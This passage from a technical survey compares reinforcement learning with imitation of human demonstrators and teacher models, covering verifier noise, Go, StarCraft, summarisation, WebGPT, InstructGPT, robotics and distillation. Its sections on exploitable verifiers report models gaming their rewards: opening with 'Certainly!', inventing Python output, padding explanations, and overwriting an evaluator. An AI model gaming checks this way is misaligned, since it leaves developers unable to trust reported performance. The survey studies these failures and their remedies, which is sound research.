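where η is the learning rate and s(w) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the learner drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted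 rewards.

According to this theory, a verifier barely better than a coin toss would eventually let the learner outperform any demonstrator. Some experiments come close to this prediction. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of training questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. The model learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped, which makes J zero.

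In the same experiments, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. Flipping the reward on 10% of individual attempts, rather than on whole questions, lowered another model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. On MATH-500, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could often complete the benchmark's problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. The related Qwen2.5-7B may have seen them too, which could partly explain its tolerance for noise.

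Researchers also disagree about whether random noise only slows training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that it also makes the end point worse. The answer seems to depend on the training setup. With a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference model stays the same while the verifier's signal gets weaker, so J affects the balance at which training settles. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

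In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. At the same J of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were wrong answers accepted and 16.0 when most were right answers rejected. It scored 20.8 with clean rewards.

### Errors the learner can trigger

Real verifiers make systematic mistakes, and a learner can discover what triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in an exact checker for sums with several terms. Without these mistakes, training raised their models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

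Wrongly rejecting answers mostly delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected nearly everything. One version of the verifier gave no credit for answers in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic, while an OLMo model learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. In one version, any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed. The model learned to open with "Certainly!" and usually still worked through the sum correctly, but once every attempt passed, training did little to improve it. In another version, any answer containing "python" passed. The model began writing Python code, which it could not run, and then made up a result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the intact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

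Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the learner already used the trigger and on whether attempts containing it were better or worse than average. A trigger that went with bad attempts caused collapse if it was common but usually disappeared if it was rare. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, accuracy levelled off. Accepting errors in only one direction let through strictly fewer wrong answers but gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to aim in that direction.

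Learned verifiers can have triggers that nobody planted, which make them accept wrong answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths using a rule-based checker, with a small language model reviewing the answers it rejected. Fine-tuning this reviewer to verify answers made it more accurate on a fixed test set but worse for training. From about step 450, the rewards it gave kept rising while those from a stronger judge, GPT-4o, fell. The best version of the learner averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks with the fine-tuned reviewer, compared with 57.3% with the original one. Empty characters or garbled text could fool all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, while those that output only a verdict were much harder to fool.

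A flawed verifier can wipe out the whole gain over imitation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that explained why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered. The policies were small enough for a program to work out the true reasons exactly. The model scored 0.731 after fine-tuning, and reinforcement with exact rewards raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers then used a verifier that checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but ignored irrelevant extras. The model learned to name eight features when three would do. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667, below where it had been after fine-tuning. The damage recurred in all ten replication runs, although its size varied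 a lot.

A simpler verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every attempt did, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these failures before training by giving each verifier pairs of explanations and counting how often it chose the worse one. The verifier that ignored extras did so 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. This audit takes little effort, but it needs some examples whose true quality is known, and it must include the tricks the learner might find.

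A verifier that accepts some wrong answers does not always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that some wrong programs could pass. Training did not make such programs more common in any of three model families, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The tests were still informative on average, and the models apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps.

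### Verifiers that get worse as the learner improves

The odds calculation treats the two rates as fixed, but a better learner may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate was therefore at most 3.1 for the weak model and 1.2 for the strong one. Such a verifier could help early in training but become useless as the learner improves.

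Human judges may face the same problem. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Some questions involved false claims that people easily spot, and others involved false claims that people often miss. Rewarding accuracy raised the smallest model's score by 26 points on the first kind and 17 points on the second, so errors that people often miss made up a larger share of those that remained.

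Using a better judge delays the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, and a strong judge agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern elsewhere, in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% judge were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, J would be 0.62, which should be ample if its errors were random, but they probably weren't.

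### What the remedies cost

**A KL penalty.** This penalty limits improvement as well as exploitation. The closed-form solution given earlier shows the trade-off. Take the example in which 30% of the clone's answers are right and pass nine times in ten, 14% are wrong and always pass, and 56% are wrong and never pass. The ideal policy under each penalty weight β would have the following accuracy:

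| Penalty weight β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 22% |

A heavy penalty leaves many of the clone's ordinary mistakes in place, while a light one allows wrong answers that the verifier always accepts to dominate. No penalty setting reaches the demonstrator's 60%, although a single round of filtering reaches 66%.

The KL penalty can't separate improvement from exploitation because it measures only distance from the reference model. Raising the share of right answers from 30% to 60% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.19. With the same divergence, the learner could instead raise the share of wrong answers that the verifier always accepts, from 14% to 39%. When the reference model is a clone of the demonstrator, staying very close to it prevents most exploitation but also rules out doing much better than the demonstrator.

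Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early requires no extra computation, but a developer has to measure true quality during training to know when to stop.

**Pessimism over several reward models.** A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest score, as Setlur and colleagues' learner does in theory. Suppose each of five verifiers accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all five accept 59% of right answers and 0.03% of wrong ones, a ratio of more than 1,800. If they all accept the same wrong answers but reject right ones independently, all five accept 59% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The ratio is then about 3, which is worse than the 4.5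 from a single verifier.

Real verifiers share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. The developer also pays to train and run every extra model. Pessimism can also penalise a good answer just because it is unusual.

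**Retraining the verifier.** As the learner changes, people can judge its new answers and the developer can train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\big(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\big)$$

At the distance where a single reward model would have peaked, four stages give 2.4 times the gain. This figure assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be summed, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Each stage also requires new human judgements.

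Retraining a verifier on known tricks protects it less against new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned to reject the strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses from earlier runs, but a new search still found strings that fooled the judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

Where an exact checker exists, using it removes the problem, and it can help even if it takes too many resources to use all the time. When Egashira and colleagues used the intact checker on one step in ten, models that had levelled off went on improving. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on half the steps. The models usually kept using the trigger, but also learned to give right answers.

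Exact checkers often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues found that when rule-based maths checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and more when the answers came from stronger models. Adding a small language model as a reviewer raised the learner's average score by 2.3 points but lengthened training by about a quarter. It also reintroduced a learned verifier, which the learner might eventually exploit.

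A checker can also work without error and still check the wrong thing. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a model has to make sure that the statement matches the original problem. Unit tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. A learner that can edit the tests may pass them without fixing the code. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

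## Comparisons with human demonstrators

The rules of a game determine who won, so the verifier makes no mistakes. Games also have many human demonstrators with recorded matches and published ratings. Much of the early evidence that reinforcement can beat people therefore comes from Go and StarCraft. Later experiments with text and robots mostly used learned verifiers, and it is harder to tell whom their models beat.

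### Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained without any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program then runs 1,600 simulations from that position, using the network to choose promising moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network does alone.

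AlphaGo Zero plays against itself in this way, and training then minimises

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a penalty on large parameter values. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, p_a is the network's probability and π_a is the probability that the search gives it. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. This demonstrator keeps improving, because each new search uses the better network, so copying it doesn't run into a fixed ceiling.

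Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted a record 60.4% of the moves correctly, and was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting both human moves and the results of professional games. But when the two played with 0.4 seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was winning within 24 hours of starting to train.

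Reinforcement therefore beat imitation with the same architecture and time per move. The amount of training data differed, since AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games of its own in three days.

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the demonstrators is indirect but very strong. After those three days, it won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

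| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan and far weaker than AlphaGo Lee. The network and search together surpassed the best professionals, but these results don't show whether the network could have done so alone.

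DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its win over AlphaGo Master is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Master used hand-designed descriptions of the board as well as training on human games. Comparing the two networks of the same design is a better test. So is looking at the style of play, since AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known.

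### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and command hundreds of units in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which began by imitating people. The researchers trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

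This clone played anonymously on the game's public server and earned an average rating of 3,699. That was higher than 84% of ranked players, but only about 200 points above the minimum rating for inclusion in its training data. If the top 22% of players qualified as demonstrators and the clone ranked in the top 16%, nearly three-quarters of the qualifying players rated higher than the clone.

AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement for 44 days against a large pool of opponents, mostly past and present versions of itself. A win scored +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its final ratings for the game's three races were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, each above those of 99.8% of ranked players. This was a very large gain over the copy, with the same network design throughout. AlphaStar could take only a limited number of actions and had to view the map through a camera, as people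 do, so superhuman speed doesn't explain the gain either.

AlphaStar also beat most of its demonstrators, but probably not the best of them. In the game's rating system, a player rated r beats one rated r′ with probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r'}{568}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Against someone rated 6,200, the minimum for the fine-tuning data, AlphaStar would win about 55% of games as the Protoss, 39% as the Terran and 26% as the Zerg. These are rough figures, since the last stage of testing had only 30 games per race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* described AlphaStar as beating "all but the very best humans".

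AlphaGo Zero did well without human games, but AlphaStar needed them. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human games | Rating in internal tests |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

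Reinforcement alone produced a player worse than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. When reinforcement started from a player trained to imitate humans but made no further use of the human games, it raised that player's rating by only 84 points. Most of the gain over imitation came from using the human games throughout training.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. A learner that fights well with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. The two-move geometry plan discussed earlier presents the same difficulty, but over a much shorter sequence. Human games show the learner strategies that it would otherwise abandon before mastering them.

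### Summaries

No rule decides which of two summaries is better, so *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human judgements as the standard. The demonstrators were Reddit users who had added short summaries to their own posts, about 123,000 of which remained after filtering. The researchers trained a model to imitate these summaries, trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons by paid raters, and then used reinforcement learning to train the imitation model against the reward model.

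Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred to them only 43% of the time.

Length explains part of this, because the reinforced models wrote longer summaries, which cover more of the post. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. The correction lowered the reinforced models' scores by about five points, but raters would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a clone of the same size.

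The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training harder against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse. This was an early case of the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

A bigger concern is that the demonstrations may not have been good. The raters judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, but Reddit users write their summaries for people who have the post in front of them, and may just want to end with a joke or a question. Beating these summaries doesn't show that a model could beat a careful person trying to meet the raters' standard.

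On one set of news articles, a program could beat the human demonstrator without learning anything, by copying the first three sentences of each article. The usual reference summaries for this set are the highlights that news sites print alongside the articles. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences 6.23, or 5.68 after adjusting for length. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which the highlights did much worse. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, often because the headline had already made it, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article.

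The experiment also didn't spend the same amount on human work for each method. Raters spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the researchers could not afford to spend an equal amount on high-quality demonstrations. A clone trained on such demonstrations might have closed some of the gap.

### Answers to questions

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) provides a fairer comparison. The demonstrators used the same text-only web browser as the model and quoted sources as they answered questions, most of which came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The instructions to demonstrators and raters emphasised very similar criteria, so the demonstrators were trying to do what the raters would reward.

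The researchers trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. They then used the reward model both for reinforcement learning and to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model (best-of-64).

| Comparison | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the demonstrators | 56% |
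| Best-of-64 against the clone | 68% |
| Reinforced model against the clone | 58% |

Best-of-64 narrowly beat the demonstrators. We can estimate whether reinforcement alone would have done so using the preference formula given earlier, in which odds multiply. Best-of-64 has odds of 1.27 against the demonstrators and 2.13 against the clone, so the clone's odds against the demonstrators are 1.27/2.13, or 0.60, and raters would prefer its answer about 37% of the time. The reinforced model has odds of 1.38 against the clone, which raises the estimate to about 45%, so if the formula holds, reinforcement did not beat the demonstrators, although it did beat the clone.

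Adding reinforcement to best-of-64 gave little benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and see afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The reward model had also trained mainly on answers from clones and best-of-n selection, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement. They also found that tuning the clone's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforced model.

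Style is less of a concern here than with the Reddit summaries, because the model and the demonstrators wrote in similar styles and both cited sources. Raters also preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because many of the forum answers took little effort, and the people who wrote them were trying to give original explanations, which the raters did not look for.

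Training also rewards a model for citing convincing sources, even if they aren't representative, because raters check whether the quoted sources support the answer. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this.

People still did better than the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With best-of-64 sampling, the model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. The questions differed from those in training, and the model sometimes quoted unreliable websites.

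### Following instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a much wider range of requests to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and the rankings. The clone learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, learned from rankings of the models' answers to another 33,000.

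Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained to imitate human demonstrations. The imitation model was a reasonable baseline, since Ouyang and colleagues had used the reward model to select its best version. But InstructGPT benefited from more human data, because it learned from all the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

The contractors who ranked the training answers also did much of the judging, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes. To check, the researchers hired a separate group who had supplied no training data and whose preferences turned out to be similar. The contractors' individual tastes are therefore an unlikely explanation, though this doesn't rule out a taste that most people share, such as a liking for confident or detailed answers.

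The 73% figure shows that reinforcement beat the model trained to imitate the contractors, but it doesn't compare InstructGPT's answers with the contractors' own. Readers can easily confuse the two comparisons because people both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers.

Developers have since relied less on people for demonstrations. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), modern systems often use millions of examples that combine human-written and synthetic text. A model trained on such a mix may have no identifiable human demonstrator to compare it with.

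### Robots

A person usually demonstrates a task to a robot by steering it remotely, which tends to be slower and clumsier than using one's own hands. A robot trained to imitate these demonstrations learns the hesitations along with the skill. Reinforcement can therefore improve on the demonstrations both by failing less often and by working faster.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns directly on real robot arms. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practises, a person can correct it by taking over with a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions. A learned classifier uses the camera images to assign a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

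The objective favours finishing sooner because it applies a discount factor γ at each step, even though the reward does not directly measure speed. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 100 steps is worth 0.37 and finishing in 50 is worth 0.61. Behaviour cloning provides no such incentive and would penalise moving faster than the operator as an error.

The tasks included fitting a timing belt, assembling parts of a computer and using a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time. They succeeded on average about twice as often as robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

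This is good evidence that reinforcement outperformed imitation, because the comparison holds the amount of human data fixed, including corrections. Luo and colleagues describe the speed as "super-human" on almost all of the tasks, but the 1.8 figure is relative to the imitating robots, not to people. A robot that is faster than a person operating it may still be slower than that person working by hand.

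In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement to a much more general model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, let it practise, and had people mark each attempt as a success or failure. Operators sometimes stepped in to correct it.

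The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at any other step}\end{cases}$$

where C_fail is a large constant. From these rewards a value function learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Suppose it predicts 3,000 steps at one moment and 2,900 after another 50. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions get an advantage of +50. If the prediction had risen to 3,020 because the robot fumbled a cup, the advantage would be −70.

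During training, the model sees each action labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. It learns to predict both good and bad actions by ordinary supervised training, and it gets the "positive" label when it works on the task. People's demonstrations are scored the same way during general training, so the model can learn which of an operator's movements wasted time. Corrections always count as positive, which assumes that operators correct the robot well.

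The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run the robot made espresso for 13 hours. PPO, a standard reinforcement algorithm, did considerably worse with the same robot data, so the results also depended on how the algorithm used the scores.

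These gains are over a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The practising model had also received extra data and corrections, so this comparison, unlike the HIL-SERL one, doesn't hold human help fixed. Amin and colleagues say they want to exceed the speed and reliability of human operators, but the baselines they list are all other models. They also argue that corrections alone would not be enough, because they are hard to give consistently and can't easily show the robot how to be slightly faster throughout.

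Research in 2026 has continued to combine human help with reinforcement. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations per task and adds corrections during practice, on tasks including precise assembly and handling soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems of this kind for using reinforcement to learn a whole task, including parts that may not need it, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

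### How good the demonstrators were

Apart from Go, the results look less impressive when the demonstrators were in a better position to do well. Reddit users were not writing for the raters, and a small reinforced model beat them easily. WebGPT's demonstrators knew the criteria, and a far larger model needed 64 attempts to win 56% of the time. StarCraft players had good reason to play their best, and the strongest of them stayed ahead of the model. The tasks and models differ, so this pattern is only suggestive, but a study that reports a win over human demonstrators should state what those people were trying to do and how long they had.

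Go is the exception, because its experts were playing to win and still lost by a wide margin. AlphaGo Zero had an exact score however well it played, could easily play millions of practice games, and used search to look for a better option at every move. A robot can't practise millions of times, and a reward model becomes less reliable as the learner's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs is closer to Go in these respects, and AI systems have since solved problems there that no human demonstrator could.

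All of these learners except AlphaGo Zero trained on human demonstrations. They were also scored on something that imitation ignores, such as winning, satisfying a rater or finishing quickly. Reinforcement could add much less when the demonstrators had already been working towards the same goal with time and good tools.

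## Comparisons with stronger models as teachers

A strong model is often a more convenient demonstrator than a person. It can write hundreds of thousands of solutions, and its token probabilities can score anything a student model writes. In several well-known experiments, small models improved more by learning from such a teacher than through reinforcement.

### Where the teacher wins

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name, compares two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than the one trained by reinforcement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that students of this kind were trained on about 800,000 examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

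Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also reports how much compute training used. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained to imitate a teacher's solutions. They then continued its training with either reinforcement or on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token the student writes. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

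| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | Not given |
| Then reinforcement | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores with a tenth of the GPU hours. The pass@64 results are less informative, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem.

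Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result. Imitating a teacher's solutions to 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that imitation alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, at 9 to 30 times the computation. The higher figure includes the computation used to generate the teacher's solutions. The comparison with reinforcement is less direct because the lab took its reinforcement figures from the Qwen3 report instead of doing its own run.

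Part of the saving comes from the teacher reading the student's text in one pass, which takes much less computation than writing a solution. The teacher can also score an attempt before the student finishes it, whereas an answer checker needs the final answer.

### What the teacher had already learned

DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with a large reinforcement run. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement alone took DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from demonstrations, scored 79.8%. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 69.7% by imitating DeepSeek-R1. This result depended on the teacher's reinforcement run, although the student needed none of its own.

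These experiments therefore compare reinforcement on a small model with imitation of a large model that reinforcement had already improved. The 1,800 GPU hours in the Qwen3 table exclude the teacher's training. If a developer spends 100,000 GPU hours on reinforcement for a large teacher, imitation at the Qwen3 rates saves about 16,000 hours per small student, so the developer recovers the teacher's hours with the seventh student. If the developer wanted the large model anyway, imitation saves hours from the first student. But a developer who needs only one small model and has no teacher available would do better to train it directly with reinforcement.

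Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested how much the teacher's reinforcement matters. Their student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. They first used the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher, then a version of it that had undergone additional reinforcement. The first teacher, which was larger but had learned from the same data as the student, improved the student little. The reinforced teacher produced much larger gains, and its student closed a larger fraction of the gap between them. A pair of Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

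A reverse experiment started with JustRL-1.5B, a version of the small DeepSeek student that reinforcement had improved. When it learned from its own earlier version by on-policy distillation, it lost almost all of that improvement. It lost just as much when it learned from the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. A teacher's test score is therefore a poor guide to whether a student should copy it.

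*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* argues that the teacher contributes less than it seems to. In its experiments, much of the learning came from making unlikely tokens even less likely, and replacing the teacher's scores with one fixed penalty worked equally well. A method based on this idea, with no teacher or verifier, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 by 35.4 points, 16.8 more than on-policy distillation did. This sounds similar to lowering the temperature, which can help because an occasional unlikely token can ruin a long solution.

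This can't be the whole explanation, because whether the student improved or got worse in Li and colleagues' experiments depended on the choice of teacher. But it means a higher score after distillation doesn't prove that the student has learned the teacher's methods. Some of the gains from reinforcement could come from the same source.

### Where the verifier wins

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for the opposite view, that SFT mainly helps on tasks like those in the training data, while what a model learns by reinforcement carries over to other tasks.

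Hou and colleagues, whose work on matching the number of training solutions was discussed earlier, wrote their paper in reply to this claim. When they trained a model to imitate one solution per problem from a larger model, it did about as well as the reinforced model on maths but worse on other kinds of reasoning, which fits the slogan.

One test accounts for much of that difference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the reinforced model scored 45.7 and the imitator 1.1. Guessing would give about 10, so the imitator's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The reinforced model leads by an average of 11.8 points across the five general tests for which the main text gives scores, but by only 3.6 points when MMLU-Pro is excluded.

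The rest of the difference depended on how much data the imitator was trained on. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in the training solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these sets also used the rare methods more often on other reasoning tasks, and solved more questions with them. Learning from only one solution to each problem at least partly explained the apparent memorising.

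In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found results favouring the verifier. They trained models from several families on the same maths questions, either by GRPO or by SFT on a teacher's solutions. For all but the smallest student, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. GRPO gave higher accuracy than SFT for every student except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT followed by GRPO did better than either alone, but limited computing power restricted that test to models with at most 3 billion parameters.

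Imitation raised pass@k more than GRPO did when k was large. This is consistent with their training objectives. Imitation spreads the student's probability over all the teacher's methods, including some the student can't carry out, while reinforcement concentrates it on methods that already work for the student. A student trained by imitation can therefore be a good starting point for reinforcement even if its accuracy is disappointing.

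These results don't contradict DeepSeek's, because Javaheri and colleagues' main teacher was far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and their tests were easier than AIME. They also matched only the questions, not the number of solutions to each, which Hou and colleagues' results suggest could change the outcome.

A coding study from July 2026 seems to show a more dramatic reversal. Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that solved 5.9% of a set of competition problems. After imitating correct solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok, it solved 2.9%. After reinforcement it solved 7.4%, with a peak of 8.8% along the way. But the test set has only 68 problems:

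| Training | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Imitation | 2 |
| Reinforcement, 200 steps | 5 |
| Reinforcement, best checkpoints | 6 |
| Reinforcement, 1,000 steps | 5 |

Kim acknowledges that a difference of one problem is within the noise, but still calls the reversal robust. The numbers don't support that, because if two equally good models solved seven problems between them, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 44% of the time.

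Kim's evidence that imitation failed to help is somewhat stronger. On 150 easier problems, the starting model solved 76.7%, and students that imitated a single teacher solved between 69.3% and 74.0%. A model with 32 billion parameters also got slightly worse with each of the three teachers. Both models could already program well, so they may have had little to learn from correct solutions to such problems. Kim did not report reinforcement results on these easier problems.

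### How far ahead the teacher is

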